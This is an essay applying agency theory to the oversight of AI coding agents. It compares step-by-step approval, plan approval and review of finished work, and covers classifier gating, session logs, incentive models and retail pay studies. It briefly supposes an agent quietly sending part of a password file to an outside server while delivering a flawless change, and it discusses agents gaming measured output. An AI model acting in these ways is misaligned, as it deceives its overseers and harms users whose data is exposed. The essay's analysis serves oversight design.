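# Behavior-based and outcome-based contracts as models for overseeing AI agents

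## Delegation, hidden actions and two kinds of contract

Agency theory studies delegation in economics and management. One party gives work to another and is affected by the results, but usually cannot watch everything the other does. Scholars developed the theory in the 1970s with employees, company managers and insurance customers in mind. People now also delegate work to AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, and they face a similar choice about what to check.

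A shop owner can pay salespeople by the hour and have a manager watch how they serve customers, or pay them a commission on what they sell. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, studied this choice in small specialty stores. She counted a salary or an hourly rate as pay for behavior, and a plan as pay for outcomes if at least part of the money depended on results, generally sales, for which the employee was personally responsible. Most of the outcome-based plans she found combined a salary with commission.

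A programmer who asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to fix a bug can choose Manual mode, in which the software stops for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. The programmer can also allow edits without approving each one and read the changes afterwards. Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub, leaves more of the review until the end. According to VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, it works in its own isolated environment, runs builds and tests there, and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for the user to review.

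Overseeing an AI coding agent is partly like overseeing employees. A programmer who approves each command resembles a manager supervising a shop floor, while one who waits for the pull request resembles an owner who pays commission.

### Principals, agents and contracts

The principal is the party that delegates the work and bears its consequences. The agent is the party that does the work. The shop owner and the programmer are principals; the salesperson and the coding agent are agents. (Computer scientists have their own use of "agent", so "AI agent" is the safer term for a model acting through tools.)

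Hidden action is anything an agent does that the principal cannot see, or can see only by spending money or effort. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave two conditions that make it a problem. The principal does not directly observe the agent's action, and the action affects the outcome without completely determining it. The second condition is necessary because if the action alone fixed the outcome, the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

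The result *x* of a delegated task depends on the agent's action *a* and on all other relevant factors *θ*, so *x* = *f*(*a*, *θ*). The principal sets a payment rule before the agent acts. Payment depends on *a* under a behavior-based contract and on *x* under an outcome-based contract. A salesperson on commission may work hard in a wet week and earn little, then idle through the week before Christmas and earn a great deal. On an hourly wage, the salesperson can earn as much by idling as by working hard unless somebody watches.

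Arrow distinguished hidden action from hidden information, in which the principal may see the action but not know whether it was the right one. A user who reads every command a coding agent proposes but cannot tell which are sensible has a hidden information problem, and more monitoring does not solve it.

"Contract" is partly a metaphor here. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), in *Agency Theory*, count informal understandings as contracts along with written terms. Their examples of behavior-based contracts include fixed salaries, close supervision, compliance rules and procedural audits, and their examples of outcome-based contracts include piece rates, commissions, bonuses and stock options. Mixtures are common, such as a fixed salary plus a bonus tied to a target. Coding agents aren't paid wages, so for AI the term must be broader still and cover any arrangement under which the principal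 rewards or accepts the agent's work. A behavior-based contract ties that reward or acceptance to what the agent does, and an outcome-based contract ties it to the results the agent produces.

### Ouchi's table

Which kind of contract a principal can use depends on what the principal can know. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins with a puzzle at a parts distributor. The company's purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers, while its warehouse needed about 1,400 employees.

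Ouchi's explanation was that the buyers could rely on prices. A buyer asked three or four manufacturers for a quote and did not need to know how efficiently any of them worked, and the buyer's supervisor could check the decision against its cost. In the warehouse, a foreman watched people pick and pack, then checked his impressions against a record of each worker's output at the end of the day. The headcounts are weak evidence for this explanation, since moving boxes takes many workers under any system of control, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff (3 of 22) than of the warehouse staff (about 150 of 1,400). Still, it is clear enough how a trustworthy measure of the result lets a principal do much less monitoring.

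From there, Ouchi drew up a table based on whether the principal understands how the work produces the result and whether the principal can measure that result.

| | Principal understands how work becomes result | Principal does not understand it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is easy to measure** | Judge conduct or result (Apollo moon program) | Judge result (women's fashion boutique) |
| **Result is hard to measure** | Judge conduct (tin can plant) | Judge neither; rely on shared values, or "clan" control (research laboratory) |

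Eisenhardt renamed the first question task programmability, which *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) defines as the degree to which someone can specify the right behavior in advance. A cashier's job is more programmable than an entrepreneur's. The second question is outcome measurability, or how easily, accurately and soon the principal can judge the result. Outcomes are harder to measure when a task takes years, when a team shares the work, or when the product is intangible. The article also proposes which contract a principal should choose based on these two variables and the riskiness of the outcome.

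Judging conduct works well in the tin can plant because engineers understand the process thoroughly. If every machine and worker follows the prescribed steps, the cans will be good, and nobody has to inspect them. In the boutique, nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but the shop can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and markdowns on leftover dresses.

The Apollo program could have used either kind of control. Engineers could specify every step of the flight, and the result was easy to measure because the capsule either returned or did not. Ouchi argued that the program would still choose to monitor conduct, with hundreds of ground controllers following each step, because a single failure would do too much harm. The outcome of a moon landing can be measured only when it is too late to correct anything. The severity of a failure is a separate consideration from the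 two axes of the table, and it matters a great deal when an AI agent can delete a database.

Neither method works in a research laboratory, because no rule of conduct reliably leads to a discovery, and a discovery's value may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to show. Ouchi argued that such organizations instead choose their people carefully, train them at length in values as well as skills, and keep up rituals (seminars, conferences, journal articles) that reward the right attitudes. He called this a clan. Medicine is similar. Arrow observed that patients cannot monitor a doctor's effort, yet the doctor's fee does not depend on whether they recover. He argued that this arrangement depends in large part on ethics that doctors absorb during their education. Eisenhardt wrote that, in the terms of agency theory, clan control amounts to assuming that principal and agent have little conflict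 over goals. Its closest counterpart in AI is alignment, the effort to give a system the aims its developers intend.

Clans cope badly with turnover and mixed membership, so an organization that cannot form one may be tempted to measure something even if the measurements are unreliable. Ouchi warned that a control system built on such measurements would probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

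### What is judged, and how much at once

The comparison between the programmer and the shop owner mixes two questions. The first is whether the principal judges conduct or results. The second is how much the principal judges at once and when, which could be a single step, a plan, or the whole job after it has ended.

Conduct can be judged afterwards from records, as in a procedural audit, which Zhang and Papagiannidis put on the behavior side. This is easy to miss in a shop, where the manager watches conduct all day and the sales commission arrives at the end of the month. Management textbooks treat timing as a separate subject. Lumen Learning's *The Control Process*, for instance, sorts controls by whether they operate before, during or after an activity. *The Control Function of Management*, a 1982 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, criticized the habit of equating control with measurement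 and feedback, because such a system is often infeasible and, where feasible, often inferior to other techniques.

For AI agents, the second question has three main answers. Step-level approval is a decision to allow or refuse each action before it runs. Plan-level approval is a decision on a proposed course of action before any of it runs. Trajectory-level approval is one decision on a completed task, where the trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Combining these with the answers to the first question gives the following.

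| Form of approval | When the decision comes | What the reviewer has to go on | What the reviewer can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level | Before each action | One command or edit | Conduct |
| Plan-level | Before the planned work | A written proposal | Intended conduct |
| Trajectory-level, result only | After the task | The finished change and its test results | Result |
| Trajectory-level, with the record | After the task | The finished change and the log of actions | Conduct, result or both |

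Approval before an action runs is always behavior-based, because there is no result yet to examine. The reviewer may try to forecast the result, but is still judging the proposed action. Approval afterwards can be behavior-based or outcome-based, depending on whether the reviewer examines the agent's conduct or its results.

People reviewing the work of GitHub's Copilot coding agent can apply either kind of contract. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log of a Copilot session contains the model's internal reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, change it and check its work. Since March 2026, each commit (a saved set of changes) by the agent has carried a permanent link to the full log, for use in code review or a later audit, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). One reviewer might run the tests on a pull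 request and merge it if they pass, while another who also reads the log might reject the same pull request because of how the agent arrived at the change.

The difference matters most for conduct that doesn't affect the result. Suppose a coding agent, while looking for a setting, opens a file of passwords and sends part of it to an outside server. The finished change could still be flawless, so reviewing it wouldn't reveal the leak. A log of the agent's actions would, but only if someone read it.

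Poor task programmability is also a smaller obstacle to behavior-based review than the table suggests, because a reviewer who knows the work well can judge a trajectory afterwards without rules written beforehand. Ouchi's tin can plant needs such rules, but Arrow pointed out that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. A senior programmer may likewise recognize a reckless shortcut in a log without having had a rule against it.

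Actual products mix the forms. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model normally explores the code and writes a proposal, but does not edit the source until the user approves. The user can then still choose to approve each edit separately. One of the approval policies for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and ask only when it needs to go beyond it. Copilot users can also send a correction mid-session, which takes effect once the current tool call finishes.

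The reviewer can also be a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans from August 14, and current versions start interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode by default. Software therefore now does much of the step-level checking that users used to do. The customers quoted in the announcement include teams whose engineers receive finished pull requests to review. These teams combine step-level control by software with trajectory-level control by people on the same task.

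### Feedback in training and permission in use

The choice between judging an AI agent by its conduct and judging it by its results arises in both training and use. During training, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make whatever scored well more likely. Scoring each intermediate step is called process supervision, and scoring only the final result is called outcome supervision. During use, a user or an organization decides which actions the agent may take and which of its work to accept.

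Training feedback is the closer analogue to pay. The developers choose a scoring rule, the model acts, and the rule determines its score. The mechanism differs, because a salesperson works now to earn a commission later, whereas training changes the model itself. Still, both shape what an agent tends to do over many repetitions.

Requiring permission differs from a contract in Arrow's sense, which pays the agent after the act, based on what the principal then observes. Such a contract can make a bad act less attractive, but once the agent has acted badly, the principal can only withhold the money. A user who refuses a command prevents the act whether or not the agent cares about rewards, provided the user recognizes the bad command in time. This is a large advantage over any payment rule when the action cannot be reversed, such as wiping the only copy of a file. Ouchi saw much the same advantage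 in monitoring a moon flight step by step.

The term "step-level" can mislead because it is used for both process supervision and the approval of an agent's individual commands. Process supervision gives feedback on steps the model has already produced, so it can reward or penalize a step but can't block it. Evidence that it trains better models would not by itself show that users should approve agents' commands one at a time. Nor would careless approval by users count against process supervision.

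A veto also applies to a single action, not the whole task. Anthropic reports that when auto mode blocks an action, the model usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

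## The standard economic model of when to monitor and when to pay for results

Ouchi's table sorts jobs by what the principal can know, but it leaves out the cost of learning more. A shop owner who already pays commission could also hire a floor manager to watch the staff. Whether the manager is worth the salary depends on how much luck affects sales, how well the manager can judge effort, and how much the staff dislike an unpredictable income. Economists combine these factors in a simple model, and much of the advice about monitoring and paying for results either follows from it or corrects it.

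### Paying a share of output

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the model for a general cost of effort. A quadratic cost keeps the algebra short.

An agent chooses a level of effort *e*, which the principal cannot see. Output is *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck and measurement error, with mean zero and variance *v*. The principal pays a fixed sum *s* plus a share *b* of output. Effort costs the agent *ce*²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the one before. The principal cares only about average profit. The agent also dislikes risk, and *r* measures how strongly.

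Two assumptions give risk a simple price. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the agent has an exponential utility function, which means that the agent dislikes a given gamble equally at any level of wealth. An uncertain wage is then worth its average minus *r*/2 times its variance. Only the share *b* of the noise reaches the agent, so the variance of the wage is *b*²*v*, and the agent values the job at

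*s* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*v*/2.

One more unit of effort earns the agent *b* and costs *ce*, so the agent works until the two are equal, at *e* = *b*/*c*.

The principal's average profit is (1 − *b*)*e* − *s*. Adding this to the agent's value gives the joint surplus. The fixed sum *s* cancels out because it only moves money from one party to the other. Replacing *e* with *b*/*c* leaves

surplus = *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²*v*/2.

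A principal who must offer the agent some minimum can set *s* to meet it and keep the rest, so the principal wants this surplus to be as large as possible. Raising *b* slightly adds output at a rate of 1/*c*, and adds costs of effort and risk at a rate of *b*/*c* + *rbv*. The best share makes these rates equal:

*b* = 1/(1 + *rcv*).

Putting this back into the surplus gives *b*/(2*c*).

If output contains no noise, or the agent does not mind risk, the best share is 1 and the surplus is 1/(2*c*), the most any contract could achieve. The best share falls as the noise or the agent's dislike of risk increases. It also falls as *c* increases, because an agent whose costs rise steeply responds little to a larger share, so the same risk produces less effort.

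If *c* and *r* are both 1 and the variance of output is 4, the best share is 0.2. The agent then supplies 0.2 units of effort and produces 0.2 units of output on average. The effort costs 0.02 and the risk costs 0.08, which leaves a surplus of 0.10. Without noise the surplus would be 0.50, so a principal who can judge this agent only by results loses four fifths of the possible surplus.

In the one-shot version of the model, paying a constant share of output is an arbitrary restriction. The optimal contract there is linear only under very special assumptions, according to *Incentives Between Firms and Within*. The economist James Mirrlees showed that when noise is normally distributed, a principal can get as close as desired to the full surplus by paying a fixed wage and imposing an enormous penalty after an extremely bad result. Such a result is so much more likely under low effort that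 it is nearly proof of slacking, and a hard-working agent almost never incurs the penalty.

Holmström called this example extremely unrealistic, and he and Paul Milgrom found in 1987 that it depends on the agent choosing effort only once. A real salesperson can see the month's running total and may push sales into the next month after earning the bonus or losing any chance of it. If the salesperson instead earns a constant share of sales, the reward for one more sale is always the same, so delaying it gains nothing. Holmström and Milgrom proved that a linear contract is optimal when the agent can keep adjusting effort as results come in. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, credit Gabriel Carroll with a second defense of linear contracts, which is that they give the principal the best guaranteed profit when the principal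 knows only some of the actions open to the agent.

### Adding a measure of behavior

The shop owner now hires the floor manager, whose rating of the agent is *y* = *e* + *δ*. The error *δ* has variance *u* and is independent of the noise in output. The wage becomes a fixed sum plus *b* times output plus *g* times the rating.

Both measures reward the same effort, so the agent works until *e* = (*b* + *g*)/*c*. Effort depends only on the total weight, *b* + *g*, but the cost of risk, now *r*(*b*²*v* + *g*²*u*)/2, also depends on how that weight is split. Moving a little weight from output to the rating reduces this cost whenever *bv* is greater than *gu*. The best split therefore has *bv* = *gu*, so each weight is proportional to the precision of its measure, which is one divided by the variance.

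With this split, the two measures are equivalent to a single measure whose precision is the sum of theirs. Its variance *V* satisfies 1/*V* = 1/*v* + 1/*u*. The total weight is 1/(1 + *rcV*), and the surplus is again the total weight divided by 2*c*.

In the example, output has a variance of 4, so its precision is 0.25. If the manager's rating has a variance of 1, its precision is 1. The combined precision is then 1.25, the combined variance is 0.8, and the total weight is 1/1.8, or 0.56. Four fifths of that weight should go on behavior.

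| What the principal observes | Weight on output | Weight on behavior | Effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.20 | none | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Manager's rating only | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Effort itself, without error | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The manager raises the surplus from 0.10 to 0.28, so hiring the manager is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.18. Effort nearly triples, which accounts for most of the gain. An agent can accept stronger incentives when each unit of reward depends less on luck.

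The value of monitoring depends heavily on how noisy output is. If the variance of output were 0.25 instead of 4, output alone would support a share of 0.8 and a surplus of 0.40, and adding the same manager would raise surplus by less than 0.02. If the variance were 100, the manager would add about 0.25. Likewise, a principal who already has the manager's rating gains only 0.03 by also counting output.

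With *r* = 0, the manager adds no value, because monitoring in this model creates value only by protecting the agent from risk. The agent keeps all the output, works at full effort and produces a surplus of 0.50 no matter how noisy output is.

The rating *y* measures useful effort, not activity in general. If a manager sees every action but cannot tell which ones help a sale, the rating's variance is very large, so the formula gives it almost no weight. This is how the model includes Arrow's hidden information problem.

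### The informativeness principle

The precision rule depends on the linear wage and the normal noise. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked more generally when a principal can improve a contract based on output by also using another signal *y*.

The answer has become known as the informativeness principle. The signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what output already reveals. Formally, a signal has no value when the joint probability of output and signal, given action *a*, splits into two factors:

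*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*).

The action appears only in the factor that does not contain *y*, so anyone who already knows the output can learn nothing more about the action from the signal.

Suppose good locks make a home burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss gives the insurer no further evidence about the locks. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible after any burglary and cover everything above it.

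Under the principle, any informative signal has some value if it is free, no matter how noisy it is. The principal can give a very noisy signal a small weight. For small weights, the improvement in incentives is proportional to the weight and the cost of risk is proportional to its square, so a small enough weight improves incentives by more than it adds in risk. In the shop example, a rating with a variance of 100 raises the surplus from 0.100 to 0.103. Holmström concluded that even casual supervision can benefit both parties.

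He also pointed out that the result does not give the size of the benefit, which is easy to forget when citing the principle in favor of more monitoring. A gain of 0.003 is real but too small to justify even a minute of someone's time.

Information about circumstances can be as useful as information about conduct. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine may also fail because of a part he does not control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. The principal can then account for some of the luck in the result without watching him work.

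A signal also doesn't have to be available every time to be useful. The principal can investigate only when the result is bad enough, or at random, and still get useful information while saving most of the cost. For example, a reviewer might open a coding agent's session log only after a test fails. Holmström noted that if the check is perfectly accurate and the penalties are heavy, even a very small chance of inspection is enough to make the agent choose the right action.

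The theorem assumes that the agent is risk averse and has a utility function that separates money from effort. It also assumes that both parties hold the same beliefs about luck and that the wage can depend on the measures in any way. Holmström warned that if the principal considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones, an informative signal may not improve them.

The proof also assumes that an agent who is deterred from working slightly less is deterred from every other deviation. Economists call this the first-order approach. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, gave an example of how it fails. An employee can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project of personal interest. A record of office hours reveals shirking, but it has no value if the employee is really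 tempted by the far-fetched project, since the employee will be at the office on either project. A targeted audit of the investment would be useful in that case.

Chaigneau and colleagues then proposed a stricter version of the principle, which requires the signal to help distinguish the desired action from every alternative. This version can still fail when several temptations are exactly balanced, but they proved that such cases are vanishingly rare. Monitoring therefore has to provide information about what the agent is tempted to do, which the principal may not know.

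Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, studied an agent who has to exert effort to produce a new project and then honestly announce that it exists. They found that whether a variable belongs in the agent's contract depends on how severe the control problem is, as well as on whether the variable is informative.

### Agents who do not mind risk

Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that monitoring has zero value at *r* = 0 for contracts of any shape, not only in the linear model.

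Their proof starts with any contract, however much it relies on monitoring, and replaces it with a sale. The agent keeps all the output and pays the principal a fixed fee equal to the principal's average profit under the original contract. The principal is no worse off, because the fee matches that average and carries no risk. The agent could carry on as before for the same average income, and will change only for something better. A contract that uses output alone can therefore match or beat any contract that uses monitoring.

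In Harris and Raviv's model, both parties observe output and agree on the odds, and the agent dislikes effort. They found that monitoring can bring gains only if the agent is risk averse and the principal is also unable to observe the luck affecting the result. When luck is observable, the principal can infer the agent's action by subtracting luck from output. Arrow's second condition for hidden action relies on the same inference.

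The sale also requires an agent who can always pay the fee. In the shop example with *r* = 0, the agent produces 1 unit on average at a cost of 0.50, so the fee could be as high as 0.50. But with a variance of 4, output falls below 0.50 about 40 percent of the time, and the agent then has to make up the difference from savings, which few employees would or could agree to do.

Contract theorists in computer science now usually rule out payments from the agent to the principal, a restriction known as limited liability. The model that Dütting and colleagues present as standard includes this restriction and assumes that both parties are risk neutral. In their running example, an agent can do nothing, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2, and the principal's average rewards are 0, 4 and 6 respectively. The best contract based on results pays 3 if the best outcome occurs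 and nothing otherwise. The agent then works hard and receives 2.5 on average, which leaves the principal with 3.5.

A principal who could see the work would pay 2 for it and keep 4. Monitoring is worth up to 0.5 to the principal, even though neither party in the example minds risk. The joint surplus is 4 either way, so all of the principal's gain comes out of the agent's pay. Harris and Raviv's theorem is correct, but it applies only to agents with enough money to cover losses under the contract.

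Harris and Raviv also worked out the best contract for a risk-averse agent when the monitor is imperfect. If the monitor's reading is good enough, the principal pays the agent on an agreed schedule. Otherwise, the principal pays a lower fixed amount, which in employment usually means dismissal. Accepting or rejecting a piece of work is more like this contract than like a commission.

In a special case they solved in full, the principal should respond to a less precise monitor by judging more leniently and paying more to agents who pass. Agents still put in less effort and are dismissed more often. Holmström objected that monitors of this type are of limited interest because their errors have a fixed maximum size. A sufficiently bad reading therefore proves that the agent shirked, and a harsh enough penalty works almost as well as seeing the action directly.

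Harris and Raviv pointed out that in these models, a principal who knows the agent's preferences can calculate exactly how hard the agent will work under any contract. The principal therefore learns nothing new from monitoring but should still pay for it, because rewards and penalties have to be tied to an observable measure. In economic theory, the purpose of monitoring is to change what the agent does, and finding out what the agent did is only a means to that end.

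### Eisenhardt's ten propositions

In her 1989 review, Eisenhardt turned the theory into ten testable propositions. She assumed that the agent is more risk averse than the principal, because an investor can spread money over many companies while most employees have one job. She described the heart of the theory as a trade-off between the cost of measuring behavior and the cost of measuring outcomes and transferring risk to the agent.

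The first two propositions are about what keeps an agent acting in the principal's interests, and the other eight are about which kind of contract is more efficient.

| No. | Condition | Predicted effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract rewards outcomes | Agent acts more in the principal's interest | The same actions now benefit both parties |
| 2 | The principal can verify behavior | Agent acts more in the principal's interest | The agent realizes that deception will not work |
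| 3 | More information systems, such as budgets, reports and boards | Favors behavior-based contracts | They reveal conduct, so the principal can pay for it directly |
| 4 | More outcome uncertainty | Favors behavior-based contracts | Shifting risk to the agent becomes more expensive |
| 5 | A more risk-averse agent | Favors behavior-based contracts | The agent demands more for carrying the same risk |
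| 6 | A more risk-averse principal | Favors outcome-based contracts | The principal gains by passing risk on |
| 7 | More conflict between their goals | Favors outcome-based contracts | An agent who wants what the principal wants needs no reward for results |
| 8 | A more programmable task | Favors behavior-based contracts | Conduct is easier to observe and evaluate |
| 9 | A more measurable outcome | Favors outcome-based contracts | Slow, shared or intangible results are a poor basis for pay |
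| 10 | A longer relationship | Favors behavior-based contracts | The principal learns about the agent and can assess behavior more readily |

Several of these propositions follow directly from the linear model. Propositions 4 and 9 concern the noise in output, which the model treats the same way whether it comes from bad luck or bad measurement. Propositions 3 and 8 concern the precision of the measure of behavior. Proposition 6 requires a small extension, because the model so far assumes the principal is risk-neutral. If the principal in the shop example dislikes risk as much as the agent does, and the noise reflects real luck in the profits rather than measurement error, the agent's best share of output rises from a fifth to more than half.

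Proposition 5 is easier to misread because behavior-based contracts include both salaries and supervision. A salary removes risk by not depending on any measure, whereas supervision adds a measure. In the linear model, more risk aversion calls for a contract closer to a salary, but not necessarily for more supervision. Output gets one fifth of the total weight and behavior four fifths at any level of risk aversion, *r*, because the split depends only on the precision of the measures. If *r* rises from 1 to 10, the total weight on both measures drops from 0.56 to 0.11, and the value of the floor manager drops from 0.18 to 0.04. An agent that risk-averse should receive something close to a flat salary, and the principal should expect little effort in return.

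Proposition 7 involves the same ambiguity. Eisenhardt wrote that an agent with no conflict of goals will behave well "regardless of whether his or her behavior is monitored". A salary suits such an agent, and it counts as a behavior-based contract even though nobody needs to monitor the agent. The proposition therefore gives no reason to supervise loyal agents more closely than disloyal ones.

Proposition 10 seems the least secure. Over time, a principal learns to read an agent's conduct, but results also accumulate, and an average over many months contains much less luck than any single month. Holmström's 1979 article noted that repetition reduces the effects of uncertainty and exposes bad behavior more accurately. A long relationship improves both measures, and nothing in the argument shows that it improves the measure of behavior more.

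The table also presents the two contracts as alternatives, but the models allow them to be combined. Under the precision rule, every independent measure that responds to effort should get some weight. Using only one becomes reasonable when measurement has a cost, because the second measure is often worth much less than the first. Researchers have compared many of these predictions with how firms pay people.

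### Jobs with more than one task

The model so far gives the agent a single task, and the agent chooses only how much effort to put into it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to teach harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. The one-task model can represent only the supporters' view, because it gives the teacher no other task to neglect.

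Let the teacher have two tasks that matter equally to the school. The school can measure the first (basic skills) with noise of variance *v*, and cannot measure the second at all. The teacher does some of both without any bonus. Let *k* be the extent to which time on one task makes time on the other more costly, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks that compete completely. With the other cost terms set to 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task becomes

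*b* = (1 − *k*)/(1 + *rv*(1 − *k*²)).

When the tasks are unrelated (*k* = 0), this reduces to the earlier result, with the same reward of 0.2 for *r* = 1 and *v* = 4. The reward falls to 0.125 at *k* = 0.5 and to zero at *k* = 1. Even if the school could measure basic skills perfectly, the best reward would still fall from 1 to 0.5 to zero over the same values of *k*. With a larger bonus for test scores, the teacher gives up more by doing anything else. When the tasks compete completely, the school can protect the unmeasured one only by paying no bonus.

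Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result concerns a home contractor. Late work hurts homeowners badly, and a bonus for finishing on time would be easy to write into a contract, yet such bonuses are uncommon in home remodeling. Suppose the contractor will willingly work up to some number of hours for a fixed price and, within that limit, has no preference about how to divide the time between working fast and working carefully. The owner can measure speed but not carefulness, and a job done without any care is worthless.

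Under a fixed price, the contractor will divide the time as the owner asks. With any bonus for speed, the contractor earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour of careful work, and so spends all the time on speed. A penalty on speed is no better, because the contractor then spends no time on it. The fixed price is therefore the best linear contract, even if the contractor is risk neutral.

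This is compatible with Harris and Raviv's result that a risk-neutral agent should always receive the full value of the output, because their model assumes that output is everything the principal cares about and that both sides can observe it. The homeowner cannot pay the contractor the full value of a well-built kitchen, because nobody can measure that value reliably. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that, for this reason, risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. An outcome-based contract needs a measure of the whole outcome, and paying for only one part of it may be worse than not paying for results at all, even if that part can be measured precisely.

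The result also changes the case for monitoring, which substitutes for paying by results in the one-task model but can make paying by results safe when there are several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that factories that pay by the piece often also check quality carefully, and that penalties for delay are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality standards.

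Two other remedies follow from the same reasoning. A principal who cannot reward the main task strongly can restrict the agent's other activities. For example, a clerk on a fixed salary needs tighter rules about running errands during working hours than a salesperson on commission, who already loses income by wasting time. The principal can also divide the work, giving one agent the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. In a school, this would mean having some teachers drill basic skills for a bonus while others teach writing for a salary.

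Holmström's lecture added a variation in which measured output is *x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂, but the principal benefits only from *e*₁. The second activity is manipulation. At Wells Fargo, for example, branch managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The bank measured the managers' performance daily and paid bonuses on it. According to Holmström, the false accounts brought in an estimated $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation.

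Suppose real work and manipulation each cost the agent half the square of the amount done, output contains no noise, and the agent is risk neutral. A share *b* then produces *b* units of real work and *b* units of manipulation. The surplus is *b* − *b*², which peaks at 0.25 when *b* = 0.5. If the principal could tell the two activities apart and pay only for real work, the best share would be 1 and the surplus 0.50. Monitoring would therefore be worth up to 0.25, even though the agent is risk neutral and output contains no noise.

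## What studies of firms and workers found

Most tests of agency theory compare the contracts that different firms already use. A researcher measures how programmable the work is, how easy it is to supervise and how risky the business is, then checks whether these features predict which workers get a salary or commission. These comparisons are evidence about efficiency only if firms tend to find the efficient contract, which researchers in this tradition usually assume. Fewer studies follow what happens when the contract changes or monitoring becomes cheaper.

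### Salary or commission in 54 stores

Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty stores in a suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area and got usable answers from 54. The average store had about 2,000 square feet of selling space and eight employees. She chose retail partly because it rules out control through shared values, which Ouchi called clan control. Such control could do little in these stores because turnover among salespeople was high, few were promoted and they went through little selection.

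Of the 54 stores, 33 paid a salary or an hourly rate and 21 paid at least partly by results. Commission made up at least 30 percent of total pay in every store that used it. Store managers filled in a questionnaire, and in most stores one or two salespeople also answered questions about the job.

| Variable | What Eisenhardt measured | Stores more likely to pay a salary | F statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
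| Task programmability | Service given to customers, effort customers put into buying, minutes spent with each buyer, time needed to learn the job | Those giving less service | 27.8 |
| Behavior measurement | Floor area, number of employees, salespeople per supervisor | Those where managers could watch staff more easily | 6.1 |
| Cost of measuring outcomes | Number of stores in the chain, private or public ownership | Those in small chains | 4.7 |
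| Outcome uncertainty | Competitors and business failure rates for that type of merchandise | Those in riskier lines | 3.6 |

All four variables had effects in the predicted direction. Programmability was significant at the 1 percent level and the next two variables at the 5 percent level. Outcome uncertainty was significant only at the 10 percent level, which many researchers would not count as a finding.

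Together the four variables accounted for 49 percent of the variation in pay plans, and a rule based on them classified 45 of the 54 stores (83 percent) correctly. Guessing "salary" for every store would have been right 61 percent of the time. Eisenhardt put the accuracy of random guesses made in proportion to the size of the two groups at 57 percent. She tested the rule on the same stores she used to fit it, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate in another shopping center. The price of the goods and the share of men on the staff, which earlier researchers had linked to salespeople's earnings, added virtually nothing.

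The result for programmability is strong, but the survey can't separate two explanations for it. When a salesperson spends half an hour with each buyer, a manager will struggle to specify the right conduct in advance. The salesperson also has more influence over whether the customer buys, and commission is a better investment when effort has a large effect on sales. These stores might therefore favor commission even if the manager could see and judge everything.

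Eisenhardt measured uncertainty with outside figures on competition and store failures, because managers could describe the riskiness of their business only in vague terms. Those figures capture the risk that a store will close rather than how much luck affects one person's weekly sales, so the weak result for uncertainty may partly reflect a weak measure. She concluded that the risk commission puts on salespeople is a modest problem in retail. This fits the stores' practice of paying commission to people who typically did not choose the merchandise, set its price or decide on the advertising.

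She also found that small chains, for which commission is expensive to administer, supervised their staff more closely. She took this as evidence that firms use supervision and commission as substitutes. But both variables are measures of size. Small chains may have small stores, where the manager can see everyone regardless of how they are paid.

In a follow-up published in 1988, she added variables from institutional theory, whose proponents explain business practices by tradition as well as efficiency. These also helped to predict who got commission. This makes it harder to infer the efficient contract from the existing one, because a store that copies its pay plan from other stores may not have worked out what suits its own staff.

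### Employees and outside representatives

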